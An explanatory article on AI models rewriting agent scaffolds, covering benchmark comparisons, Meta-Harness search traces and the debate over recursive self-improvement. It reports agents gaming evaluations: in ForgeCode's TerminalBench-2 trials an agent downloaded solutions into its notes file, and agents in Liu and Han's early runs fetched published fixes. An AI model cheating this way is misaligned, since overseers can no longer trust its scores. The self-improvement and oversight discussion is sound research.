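# AI models that improve agent scaffolds, and how fast the loop can compound

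## What an agent scaffold is and how an AI model can improve one

An AI agent is a language model combined with software, called a scaffold or harness, that lets it act over many steps. Without a scaffold, the model can only take in and produce text; it cannot open a file, run a program or keep notes from one day to the next. A scaffold consists of program code and written instructions. Language models have become good at writing both, so a model can now rewrite a scaffold, including the one it runs in. If the resulting agent is also better at rewriting scaffolds, the improvements could compound. Researchers disagree about whether they do, and about how fast.

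The terminology is not settled. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) reports that some authors use "scaffold" for what engineers put together before a run, such as the instructions and the list of tools, and "harness" for the software that carries out the run. In practice the two overlap, because the software keeps rebuilding the instructions and tools while the agent works. The scaffold does not include the thing the agent is working on or the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine what the model outputs. The boundary between scaffold and model is slightly blurred, because companies train their models to work with particular scaffolds.

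### A bug fix, step by step

Suppose that a web shop's invoice program crashes whenever an order is empty, and someone hands the bug to an agent.

The scaffold first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, the bug report and a description of each tool, and sends it to the model. The model responds with a request, such as to search the code repository for the word "invoice". The scaffold recognises the request and runs the search in a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits the damage from a mistake). It trims the result if it is too long, adds it to the conversation and calls the model again. Next the model requests a file, and then an edit that replaces one line with another. In many coding agents, the edit works only if the model quotes the old line exactly. If a single space is wrong, the scaffold returns an error and the model has to try again.

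After enough of these exchanges, the conversation outgrows the context window, the amount of text the model can process at once. The scaffold then drops or summarises the older parts, and a good one also keeps notes in files that the model can reopen. When the model outputs a message that the bug is fixed, a basic scaffold ends the run. A more careful one first runs the repository's tests, and if a test fails, it adds the error message to the conversation and the model continues. It also breaks loops in which the model repeats the same failed command, and ends the run when the agent reaches its turn limit.

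Every idea about the bug came from the model, but the scaffold determined what the model could see, what it could do and when it was finished. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, sort these jobs into four editable parts: context and state, agent control, the action interface, and verification and recovery. Gertler and colleagues prefer eight, partly to separate the sandbox from the permission rules, because an agent can delete something it should not have touched without breaking out of the sandbox.

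### The scaffold as something to optimise

Since a scaffold is a program, one can ask which program is best for a given model. Let *M* be a model with fixed weights, *H* a scaffold, *x* a task from some range of work *D*, and *τ* one complete run. Let *R* equal 1 if the run solves the task and 0 if it does not. In the formulation of Shah and Kathrotia, with the symbols slightly changed, improving a scaffold means searching for

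$$H^{*} = \arg\max_{H}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; \tau \sim P(\cdot \mid x;\, M, H)}\,[\,R_x(\tau)\,]$$

or in words, the scaffold that gives *M* the best chance of solving a random task. The average covers runs as well as tasks, because the same agent may solve a bug at one attempt and miss it at the next. Two conditions go with the formula. The average cost per task has to stay within a budget of tokens, the fragments of words in which models read and write. And a new scaffold has to pass a gate: its changed code must actually have run, and it must do no worse than the original on a separate set of tasks.

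Nobody can compute that average over all possible tasks, so researchers estimate it on a benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks with automatic grading. The estimate is the agent's pass@1, the share of tasks it solves in a single attempt. Pass@k is the share it solves at least once in *k* attempts, and is never lower than pass@1.

When a search tries many scaffolds on a benchmark and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will partly reflect luck and rules that fit only those tasks. An instruction such as "in this shop, check for empty orders" would raise the score on the invoice bug but wouldn't help with anything else. Researchers therefore divide the tasks into search tasks, which they use to choose between scaffolds, and held-out tasks, which they use only to check the winner at the end. Some papers, however, call tasks "held-out" even though the loop uses them every time it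 accepts or rejects a change, as in Shah and Kathrotia's gate. Those tasks influence which scaffold survives, so after many rounds the scores on them can also be too high.

A round is one cycle of proposing a change, testing it, and keeping or rejecting it. It usually starts from execution traces, the full records of what an agent saw, wrote and did. Reading them helps separate faults in the scaffold from limits of the model. If the trace contains the right fix for the invoice bug but the edit tool rejected it over a stray space, the scaffold is at fault, and a more tolerant edit tool would help. If every tool worked and every attempt still got the logic wrong, editing the tools is unlikely to help, and Shah and Kathrotia advise against trying. A single trace is weak evidence in either case because one failure may be a random slip, so the practice is to group failures from dozens of runs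 and look for the ones that recur.

### Who does the improving

Engineers first did this work by hand. They read failed runs and wrote better prompts, tools and retry rules, and this process produced widely used coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex CLI.

In a newer arrangement, a designer model improves the scaffold of a different model, the working model, which does the tasks. In Meta-Harness, for example, a coding agent reads the code, scores and traces of earlier scaffolds and writes new ones. One model can also fill both roles, as in Self-Harness, where the working model diagnoses its own failures and patches its own scaffold. According to Shah and Kathrotia, a capable coding model doesn't need a separate designer, but a small or specialised model does.

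Whether a model redesigns its own scaffold or another model's also affects whether gains can compound. When a strong model redesigns a weak model's scaffold, the weak agent improves but the designer doesn't, unless somebody uses the new scaffold, or a lesson from it, in later design work. A model that redesigns its own scaffold is closer to a loop, but only if it also does its design work inside the new scaffold and the changes that help it fix bugs also help it redesign agents.

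### Repeated optimisation and recursive improvement

Suppose a designer model adds a rule requiring the invoice agent to run the tests before stopping, and the agent then solves more tasks. This is a single improvement. If the designer continues for a hundred rounds, each starting from the best scaffold so far, the score may rise a lot. This repeated optimisation can be very useful, but the designer is no better at its job in round one hundred than in round one, and by then it has already fixed the easy faults. Improvement is recursive when the gains from one round make the system better at producing gains in the next.

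*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) draws the same line, based on whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next one. Showing this requires comparing the updated improver with a frozen copy of its predecessor on problems that neither has seen, as *Work Agents* (2026) points out. A rising score alone is not enough. The two should also have equal resources. In the experiments of *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), every agent has the same budget for a given task, so a higher score has to come from a better method rather than more computing.

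A program that modifies itself does not necessarily keep improving. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008) gives the example of an optimising compiler, which translates source code into a program that a computer can run and makes that program fast. The compiler is itself a program, so it can compile its own source code and become, say, 50 per cent faster. But the fast compiler applies the same optimisations as the slow one, so a second pass yields the same program again. An agent that cuts its own prompts to half their length might likewise become cheaper to run but have nothing left to cut.

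Yudkowsky's follow-up, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, compared the compiler to a man on $100,000 a year who buys one $10,000 bond and spends the $500 it pays him annually. His total earnings after *t* years rise from 100,000*t* to 100,500*t*, so they still grow linearly. An investor who starts with $100,000 in bonds at 5 per cent and reinvests 80 per cent of the interest has 100,000 × e^(0.04*t*) after *t* years, or about $739,000 after fifty. The man's earnings grow at a constant rate, d*y*/d*t* = *A*, while the investor's bonds grow in proportion to what has already accumulated, d*y*/d*t* = *Ay*.

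If a spender and an investor are each given $10,000, only the investor's income goes up. The equivalent test for scaffolds would be to give the designer model a scaffold from ten rounds ahead and see whether its next proposals are any better.

The economist Robin Hanson objected, in the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, that factors can reinforce one another in a loop without growth accelerating. Yudkowsky agreed that if returns diminish, the recursive version of a process can be slower than the original. A loop can therefore be recursive and still level off, though people often use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" as if that were impossible. Researchers at METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, found that some authors apply the term to any feedback from a model's abilities to the improvement of models, some only to feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential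 growth, and some only to growth that needs no people. The researchers stopped using it as a technical term and instead asked how strong the feedback is.

### From Good's machine to the scaffold

The idea is much older than language models. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so it could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good expected such machines to design all the later ones, and thought it more probable than not that somebody would build the first within the twentieth century. His argument does not address machines that are good at some parts of design and poor at others.

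Yudkowsky had something narrower in mind, an AI that rewrites the procedures by which it thinks. Inventing a better way to store memories is an ordinary problem for a program, but if the program stores its own memories in the old way, it can use the new method to improve itself. Yudkowsky expected such a process to "either flatline or blow up", because a gentle rise would require returns that diminish at just the right rate. Two examples of flatlining were the compiler and Eurisko, a 1980s program that modified some of its own rules of thumb, used the better rules to make a few more modifications, and then stopped improving. He thought a more capable system might far surpass human ability in weeks or hours. He reasoned from natural selection and the history of human knowledge, and warned that equations like the one for compound interest could not really describe a self-improving AI.

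A language model's counterpart to those thinking procedures lies mostly in its weights, which nobody can read and edit like a program. An agent can, however, inspect and change its scaffold without any retraining. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes this as the most concrete case of an agent rewriting itself. In July 2026, the AI researcher Lilian Weng predicted in *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement* that self-improvement was unlikely to begin with a model rewriting its own weights. She expected the scaffold to be optimised first. Mature scaffolds would then let agents carry out the research that improves the models, and smarter models would keep the scaffolds from growing too elaborate.

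This is a forecast. Weng also thinks that models may eventually absorb many of the gains made in scaffolds, much as they made most prompt-writing tricks unnecessary, although they will still need an interface to tools and outside information. If so, part of what a designer model builds this year may be redundant with the next model. She compares a scaffold to an operating system, and worries about letting a program edit the system it runs on. She thinks the permission controls and the evaluator should be kept outside the loop.

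### What a compounding loop needs

A loop that starts in the scaffold can be useful without compounding. It will compound fast enough to matter only if six premises are true.

1. Scaffolds matter. With the weights fixed, a better scaffold has to raise what an agent can do by a good margin, or there is little for any designer to win.
2. Models can improve them, and can get beyond the point that human engineers have already reached.
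3. Better models improve them more. If a strong designer finds only the changes that a weak one finds, progress in designers buys nothing.
4. The gains are general. They have to survive on tasks outside the search, and some of them have to carry over to the particular task of designing scaffolds.
5. The improver itself improves, and by enough to make up for the fact that the remaining improvements are harder to find. Without this premise the loop is repeated optimisation.
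6. Rounds are short. If every round made the system 5 per cent better at everything, including the next round, weekly rounds would multiply its performance more than twelvefold in a year. Two rounds a year would add about 10 per cent.

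## How much a scaffold adds to a model

The first of the six premises is that scaffolds matter. We can check this by holding the model fixed and comparing existing scaffolds for it.

Many teams have competed on TerminalBench-2 (also written Terminal-Bench 2.0), which makes it useful for comparing scaffolds. It has 89 long tasks, which an agent must finish alone at a computer's command line. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) lists the leaderboard results for Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model of early 2026. The model solved 58.0 per cent of the tasks in Claude Code, its maker's own scaffold, 62.9 per cent in Terminus 2, the benchmark team's scaffold, and 74.7 per cent in Terminus-KIRA, an open-source scaffold. ForgeCode reported 81.8 per cent. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 ranged from 13.9 per cent in OpenHands to 35.5 per cent in Goose. Scaffolds that a model designed have scored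 at or near the top of both ranges.

The ForgeCode figure is doubtful. Lee and colleagues could not reproduce it from the published code. According to the Terminal-Bench team, the agent begins by writing a file of notes, and in several trials it downloaded the solution from the internet and saved it in that file. The team changed those trials' scores to zero. Codesota's *ForgeCode / Claude Opus 4.6*, a page that collects leaderboard results, listed 79.8 per cent in late April 2026, so the change may have lowered the overall score by only about two points.

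That still leaves almost 17 points between Claude Code and Terminus-KIRA, and some of this gap is probably an artefact. Several teams have described repeatedly tuning their scaffolds on this benchmark, and such tuning favours changes that help only on its 89 tasks. Hardware also affects scores. When Anthropic ran one Claude model in one scaffold on the same tasks with six different allowances of computing resources, the success rate rose with the allowance, mainly because fewer runs crashed.

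### From benchmark points to training compute

Developers usually improve a model by training it with more compute, so forecasters want to know how much extra training would match the benefit of a scaffold. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced a unit for this, the compute-equivalent gain. To calculate it, researchers measure the score of a model trained with compute *C*, first without the scaffold and then with it. They then estimate *C′*, the training compute that a model of the same family would need to reach the second score without the scaffold. The gain is *C′*/*C*. A gain of 5 means that the scaffold improves the score on that benchmark as much as five times the training compute would.

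LATS is a scaffold in which a model writes several versions of a program, tests them and continues from the most promising. GPT-3.5 in LATS beat GPT-4 with a simple prompt on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. GPT-4 had taken roughly ten times as much compute to train, so LATS improved GPT-3.5 more than a roughly tenfold increase in training compute would have. LATS achieved this by using more compute at test time. It tried five continuations at each of up to eight levels and called the model twice for each, which is up to 5 × 8 × 2 = 80 times as much compute per problem as a simple prompt.

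Often no larger model is available whose score happens to match, and then the estimate depends on a trend line. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document, GPT-4 scored 15 points above GPT-3.5. LATS scored 71 and an older scaffold, ReAct, scored 32, a difference of 39 points. If each tenfold increase in training compute adds 15 points, then

$$\frac{C'}{C} = 10^{39/15} \approx 400$$

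Davidson and colleagues called this estimate very uncertain because only two models determine the slope of the line. If ten times the compute added 20 points instead of 15, the gain would fall to about 90-fold. The 17-point gap on TerminalBench-2 would convert to a gain of almost 50-fold if ten times the compute added 10 points there, but only 7-fold if it added 20. Outsiders can only guess which is closer, since they don't know how much compute went into these models.

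Most techniques in the 2023 survey had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. But the survey also covered prompting tricks and extra training, and researchers tend to publish on benchmarks where their technique does well. A high gain can also mean that more training does little for that kind of task. This problem is severe for agents, because no amount of training lets a model open a file without a scaffold, so the ratio becomes meaningless. Davidson and colleagues suggested comparing agent scaffolds with one another instead, but left that for future work because there was little data.

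There are now plenty of scaffold comparisons, but those from 2026 mostly report gains in percentage points rather than compute. Some of them allow a cruder comparison between the effect of changing the scaffold and the effect of changing the model. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports that scores on the Agents' Last Exam benchmark spanned 4.9 points across five scaffolds with the same model, and 16.8 points across twelve models in the same scaffold.

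### Whether stronger models need less help

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scored 33 per cent on it with a basic set-up and 62.2 per cent with a more elaborate one, according to an earlier study quoted in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026). In 2024, many researchers thought that a model needed special commands for viewing and editing files, which the SWE-agent scaffold supplied.

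Its successor, mini-SWE-agent, has a core of about 100 lines of Python. It gives the model only a command line and never trims the conversation. Gemini 3 Pro still reaches 74 per cent with it, according to the project's own page, *mini-swe-agent*. For *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven scaffolds. They noted that this score is in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger, although the figures come from different models and dates. They think the additional code in commercial products serves safety, error recovery and cost control more than task completion.

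One explanation is that strong models now build tools that engineers used to supply. A model that can write its own search script, for example, has less use for a search tool. Another is that models may remember the fixes from training, and so need less help from a scaffold. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) warned that the benchmark was increasingly contaminated, meaning that its tasks or solutions had leaked into training data.

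A poor scaffold would make evaluators underrate a model, so METR (2026) compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with the companies' products. METR measures an agent's time horizon, which is roughly how long a skilled person takes on tasks the agent has an even chance of completing. It ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop of acting and looking at the result. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, where copies of the model propose and rate several actions before each step.

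Neither product was significantly better than the scaffold it was compared with. When METR resampled the results, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7 per cent of the samples and Codex in only 14.5 per cent. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its result. The products may have been at a disadvantage because people normally use them interactively. GPT-5 in Codex, for example, sometimes finished by offering more help, although there was no user to reply. METR thought that better prompting might make the products moderately stronger.

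Other evaluators have found larger gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, reported that switching scaffolds changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 per cent for GPT-5 and 15 per cent for Kimi K2 Thinking. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 both scored higher in their makers' scaffolds than in Terminus 2. GPT-5.5 scored 83.4 per cent in Codex CLI and 78.2 per cent in Terminus 2, while Claude Fable 5 scored 83.1 per cent in Claude Code and 80.4 per cent in Terminus 2. With Opus 4.6, however, Claude Code had trailed Terminus 2 by five points.

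Differences of this size may be partly chance. Scores from ten runs of one unchanged agent on SWE-bench Verified can differ by as much as six points. Liu and Han therefore ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, then repeated many of the runs unchanged. They cut off internet access because in early runs the agents had fetched the published fix in most of their attempts. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on the larger and easier part of the benchmark, with a second figure where they repeated a run.

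| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 95.1 | 82.7, 84.0 | 78.2 | 69.7 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 93.1 | 82.7, 80.9 | 79.3 | 71.5, 70.3 |
| OpenCode | 93.4 | 82.9, 84.3 | 70.1 | 66.6 |

Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differ by 0.2 points. Opus 5.5 has little room to improve on these tasks, but it had more room on the 45 hardest tasks and still solved between 36 and 38 of them in every scaffold. Across all seven models, a typical change of scaffold altered the outcome of 13 per cent of the hard tasks, the same share as running the same agent again. Changing the model altered 26 per cent. The hard-task results are weaker evidence than the table, because 45 tasks are too few to rule out a gap of a dozen points between scaffolds for any single model.

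Using Claude Code with Opus 5, Liu and Han also removed the file-editing tools, then the command line, and then went back to a release from a year earlier. Each time, the score on the hard tasks stayed within one task of the normal runs. This counts against expecting steady gains from scaffold engineering, at least on this kind of work.

The clearest exception in the table is OpenCode with Qwen3.8-27B, which is 8 to 9 points behind. Claude Code prompts the model to continue when a response hits a length limit, but OpenCode does not. Of OpenCode's attempts, 34 ended at the limit, and 33 of those failed. Raising the limit seemed to help, but the result was not statistically significant. In an earlier comparison that Liu and Han describe, one scaffold's score rose from 19.1 to 73.4 per cent after researchers connected it properly to the benchmark. Some of the largest differences between scaffolds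 therefore seem to arise because a scaffold doesn't work properly with a given model or test. A designer model can use execution traces to find and fix such faults, but each fault only needs fixing once.

### Whether longer tasks bring the need back

Defenders of scaffolds can reply that fixing one bug is no longer a demanding test. The whole task may fit in the model's context window, but a project lasting weeks does not, so the scaffold has to select what the model sees.

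Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, imitated this situation by giving a model a small window of 20,480 tokens. One version of the scaffold passed on the full conversation. The other shortened old tool results as the window filled, and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. The first version solved 43 of 169 SWE-bench tasks, and the second solved 72. The same settings also helped three other models without retuning. Current models have much larger windows, so the experiment shows how much the scaffold can help when work outgrows the window, but not how often that happens. In Liu and Han's runs, 11 of 45 attempts by Qwen3.8-27B overflowed the window in mini-SWE-agent, but mostly on tasks that the model also failed in the other two scaffolds.

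*Built on Broken Assumptions* (BOBA, 2026) tested longer work directly by giving an agent a chain of successive requests in one code repository, where its earlier mistakes carry over. Four models attempted 58 such chains in Codex CLI, OpenHands and pi, all of which have more features than mini-SWE-agent. None of the three scaffolds raised pass@1 over mini-SWE-agent for any model. This counts against the reply, though not decisively, because each scaffold started afresh at every request, so the experiment didn't test how well a scaffold could manage a single unbroken session.

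A specialised scaffold can help on unfamiliar tasks. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, tested agents on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of games whose rules the agent must work out by playing. A general agent did worse than one with a scaffold written for these games, even with the newer model GPT-5.6-sol. The specialised scaffold contained no extra information about the rules or solutions. It organised the agent's notes and attempts, and controlled when to restart a game. The general agent already had written guidance on restarting but evidently didn't follow it reliably, since moving that decision into a small script closed 34 to 60 per cent of the gap. The better scores also used more tokens, and Rodionov couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from better organisation and how much from more thinking.

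Starace preregistered a prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. The prediction failed on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst of three scaffolds was 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7, larger than for the smaller Claude models. That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software defect, and counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. For GPT-5.5, the gap was only 6 points.

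Starace also ran the models with reasoning switched off, which probably made the scaffolds look more useful, since two of them added a separate planning step. Liu and Han found something similar with Qwen3.6, which lost 11 points without reasoning in mini-SWE-agent but none in the two larger scaffolds. A scaffold can apparently replace some of a model's own reasoning, in which case it should help less when reasoning is on.

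*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) tested this kind of substitution by training student models to do without a scaffold what a teacher model did with one. Students the same size as the teacher performed worse than it did, but larger students and students that could reason at greater length narrowed or closed the gap. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, a model that reasons only briefly cannot carry out some searches that a scaffold can run step by step, which gives a mathematical reason to expect these results. They fit Weng's expectation that future models will absorb many of today's scaffold gains, though a given model can still benefit from a scaffold on problems that need more steps than it can manage alone.

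### Cost, and designs nobody has tried

Scaffolds that solve about the same number of tasks can differ greatly in cost. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Success rates differed by 0 to 8 points, but the number of tokens per solved task differed by a factor of 40. In Liu and Han's tests with the model GLM-5.3-Flash, a solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode. Testing new scaffolds means running agents on many tasks, so a loop whose runs cost a third as much can do three times as many tests on the same budget.

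These comparisons don't show how good the best possible scaffold would be. Barbaste and colleagues found that engineers increasingly copy one another. For example, Codex adopted some of Claude Code's conventions word for word, and OpenHands can read Claude Code's plugins. Similar products would get similar scores even if a very different design could do much better. However, mini-SWE-agent and Claude Code are about as different as two coding scaffolds can be, and they perform similarly on ordinary bug fixes. A model that designs scaffolds can probably achieve more by improving them for long or unfamiliar tasks, and by cutting costs, than by building another agent to fix bugs.

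## How a frontier model searches for a better scaffold

For a loop to start, a model has to improve scaffolds that engineers have already worked on. With Meta-Harness, released in March 2026, Lee and colleagues tested whether a model can do this. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, repeatedly rewrites the scaffold of the model that does the tasks. The tasks were text classification, olympiad mathematics and the command-line tasks of TerminalBench-2.

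### One round of the search

The designer's only record of earlier attempts is a folder containing the code, scores and execution traces for each scaffold in the search. A run starts from scaffolds that people wrote, which for TerminalBench-2 were Terminus 2 and Terminus-KIRA. A script tests these and saves the results for the designer to read in the first round.

The folder soon holds far more text than fits in a context window, so the designer has to choose which files to open. During the TerminalBench-2 search, it read between 69 and 99 files a round, with a median of 82. Of the files it read, 41 per cent were code from earlier scaffolds, 40 per cent were traces, and only 6 per cent were scores or score summaries.

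The designer then writes one or more new scaffolds. A quick check removes any that crash when loaded. The script runs the working model on the search tasks in each remaining scaffold and adds the scaffold's code, scores and traces to the folder. The designer doesn't run or grade these tests itself.

```
put the starting scaffolds in the folder
test each one; save its scores and traces

repeat for N rounds:
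    the designer reads what it likes in the folder
    the designer writes k new scaffolds
    for each new scaffold that loads without errors:
        run the working model in it on the search tasks
        save its code, scores and traces in the folder

return every scaffold that no other scaffold beats
```

A search with one goal, such as accuracy, returns a single best scaffold, but adding a second goal can produce several. The text-classification search also favoured short prompts, and it ended with eight scaffolds. The scaffold that added the least text to the prompt, about 5,400 characters, was right 40.1 per cent of the time, while the most accurate added 45,500 characters and was right 48.6 per cent of the time.

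The algorithm doesn't specify which earlier scaffold the designer builds on or what kind of change it makes. In the mathematics search, the designer merged two lines of scaffolds that had each become good at a different kind of problem.

A typical run tests about 60 scaffolds over 20 rounds and takes a few hours. *HERO* (2026) reran Meta-Harness with GPT-5 in Codex CLI as the designer instead of Claude. GPT-5 wrote three scaffolds a round for 4 to 11 rounds, until the budget for test runs ran out.

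People still choose the search tasks and the starting scaffolds, and they write the designer's instructions. Lee and colleagues found that improving those instructions affected the quality of the search more than changing the number of rounds did, and they recommend a few short trial runs to debug the instructions. The instructions in their released code, Stanford IRIS Lab's *Meta-harness meta-harness-terminal-bench-2*, require a new scaffold every round and don't let the designer declare the current one optimal. Each scaffold must test one hypothesis and include a prediction of how much the score will rise. The designer may not mention particular tasks in the code, and any advice it adds should be useful to a human developer facing many unfamiliar tasks.

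### Results on three kinds of work

In the text-classification experiment, the working model received labelled examples one at a time from collections on law, medical symptoms and chemistry. The scaffold determined which examples to store and which to show the model with each new text. The best scaffold from the search reached 48.6 per cent accuracy on held-out texts. The best hand-built method, ACE, which maintains a growing set of written lessons, reached 40.9 per cent and used more than four times as many prompt tokens.

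The winning design lists all the possible categories, shows the most relevant stored example of each, and then shows pairs of similar texts that belong to different categories. It is simple and an engineer could have written it, but the researchers who built the earlier methods had not.

The scaffold also did well on nine collections not used in the search, although its lead was smaller. It averaged 73.1 per cent, against 70.2 for ACE and 69.6 for a prompt with 32 examples. Almost half of its lead over the plain prompt came from one collection, which involves classifying citations in scientific papers. Designing scaffolds may not require a frontier model. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) reports comparable results on the same task from a model with only 8 billion parameters, trained both to solve tasks and to edit its own scaffold.

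For mathematics, the designer had a library of more than 500,000 solved problems. It had to write code that chooses which solutions to show the working model before that model attempts a new problem. Over 40 rounds, the designer wrote 109 scaffolds, which the script tested on 250 olympiad-level problems. The winning scaffold sorts problems by keyword into combinatorics, geometry, number theory and everything else, and searches the library differently for each. For a geometry problem, it retrieves one hard reference problem and the two with the most similar wording. For a combinatorics problem, it retrieves twenty candidates, removes near-duplicates and ranks the rest partly by difficulty.

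On 200 new problems, this scaffold raised the average score of five models by 4.7 points, from 34.1 to 38.8 per cent. Four of the five had not been involved in the search, so the design was not fitted to one model. But an ordinary keyword search of the same library raised the average by 3.4 points, so the designer's refinements added only 1.3 points, or two or three problems out of 200. The choice of examples did matter, since solved problems picked at random lowered the scores of at least two models.

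Running in the new scaffold, Opus 4.6 solved 76.4 per cent of the tasks on TerminalBench-2, and Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 37.6 per cent. The Haiku result was the highest on the leaderboard for that model, 2.1 points above Goose. With Opus, the new scaffold scored 1.7 points above Terminus-KIRA, which it was built on, and was behind only ForgeCode, whose score is doubtful. The benchmark has 89 tasks, so each of these leads amounts to about two tasks.

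Lee and colleagues used the same 89 tasks for the search and for the final score. They defend this by treating the benchmark as a discovery problem, where the aim is to find a scaffold that does well on these particular tasks. They point out that other teams tune their scaffolds on the same tasks, and that splitting such a small and expensive benchmark would give the search too little information. They also checked the new scaffolds for text specific to individual tasks, by reading the code and by using automatic pattern matching.

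This is a fair defence of the leaderboard comparison, since the competing scaffolds had the same advantage, but it is no reason to expect the same gain on other command-line tasks. A check for task names would miss a rule that looks general but happens to suit these 89 tasks. Later analyses, such as *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026), have examined what gains like these consist of. The same caution applies to the much larger improvement in the released code, where the score on the benchmark's hard tasks alone rose from 28.1 to 46.5 per cent.

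The three experiments support, to different degrees, the premise that models can improve scaffolds. On text classification, the designer clearly beat the best earlier method, as scored on held-out texts. On TerminalBench-2, it roughly matched the best of the many engineering teams that had competed, but it did so in ten rounds, while the teams had been tuning their scaffolds by hand.

### Why the designer needs the traces

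Earlier systems also used language models to improve programs step by step, but gave them much less to read. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) presented a system for discovering algorithms. A person supplies a first program and an evaluator, which is code that gives each program a numerical score. The system keeps a database of programs and repeatedly draws one from it to improve. According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), the prompt contains that program, some earlier ones, their scores, and a description of the task. A language model responds with edits, the evaluator scores the result, and the new program goes into the database. The database favours high-scoring programs but also keeps some for being unusual. Google DeepMind (2025) used its fast Gemini Flash model to produce many ideas and the stronger Gemini Pro to produce better ones.

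This works well when the program is a single function and a score, such as its speed at multiplying matrices, captures nearly everything that matters about it. A scaffold's score is much less informative. If an agent solves 58 per cent of a set of long tasks, you can't tell from that score which of its thousands of steps went wrong.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses traces, but only a few at a time, and it changes only the prompts, not the rest of the software. It runs the current system on a small batch of tasks, then shows a model one of the prompts along with the traces, the scores and any error messages from the grading. The model diagnoses what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. If the new version does better on the same batch, GEPA tests it on a larger set of tasks and adds it to a pool of candidates.

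To choose which version of a prompt to develop next, GEPA finds the versions in the pool that score highest on each task. It discards any that another version matches or beats on every task, then picks one of the rest at random, with better odds for versions that lead on more tasks. A prompt with a mediocre average can therefore still be developed if it solves a task that no other version solves. On six tasks, GEPA beat a standard reinforcement-learning method by 6 per cent on average, with as few as one thirty-fifth of the runs.

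Lee and colleagues compared several such methods on the text-classification search, including OpenEvolve, an open-source program similar to AlphaEvolve, and a simple control in which the model makes independent attempts. The table gives the accuracy of each method's median and best scaffolds on the search tasks.

| Method | Median scaffold (%) | Best scaffold (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | 32.6 | 40.2 |
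| Independent attempts | 34.0 | 44.2 |
| OpenEvolve | 39.1 | 43.3 |
| Meta-Harness | 50.0 | 56.7 |

To find out where the advantage came from, they removed the raw traces and left the designer with the scores of earlier scaffolds. Median accuracy fell from 50.0 to about 35 per cent. Adding written summaries of the traces didn't restore it. Even the best scaffold from either restricted version was worse than the median scaffold from the version with raw traces.

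Without traces, Meta-Harness did about as well as independent attempts. The scores of earlier scaffolds apparently did almost nothing to help the designer write a better one. The traces had a large effect, but this result comes from one kind of task and one designer, and a different way of summarising the traces might have preserved more of the information the designer needed.

### A search that began with six failures

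In the log of the TerminalBench-2 search, the starting scaffold, Terminus-KIRA, scored 64.4 per cent, ten points below its leaderboard result. The scores from the search are therefore comparable only with one another.

In the first round, the designer found traces in which stray end-of-command markers had leaked into the working model's input. It concluded that the markers confused the model, which then stopped issuing commands. It wrote a scaffold that removed the markers and interrupted loops in which the model issued no commands. In the same scaffold, it rewrote the prompt to tell the agent to clean up after itself. The score fell to 58.9 per cent.

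In the second round, the designer tried to fix a different fault. Terminus-KIRA makes an agent confirm that it has finished, and some agents that had already solved the task were spending another 15 to 40 steps checking their work. The designer removed the confirmation but kept the new prompt, and the score was 57.8 per cent.

The two scaffolds contained different repairs but the same new prompt. In the third round, the designer wrote that the repairs had been "confounded with harmful prompt changes", because the instruction to clean up had led agents to delete things they still needed. It restored the original prompt and tested the marker and loop repairs alone. The score rose to 63.3 per cent, still slightly below the starting point.

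A careful engineer would proceed this way, but the evidence was weaker than the designer's notes suggest. The 4.4-point gap between the first and third scaffolds is about four tasks on a benchmark of this size, and repeated runs of an unchanged agent can differ by that much. The designer also called the two repairs proven, although no scaffold with them had yet beaten the original.

Three more rounds failed, in which the designer changed how the agent finishes, softened the wording about cleaning up, and made the scaffold wait for slow commands before calling the model again. In the seventh round, the designer noted that all six failures had altered the existing procedure, and decided to only add to that procedure. Its new scaffold runs one command before the model's first turn and puts the output in the prompt. The output lists the contents of the working folder, the available memory, and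 the programming languages and package managers on the machine. This scaffold was the best so far and became the basis of the published result.

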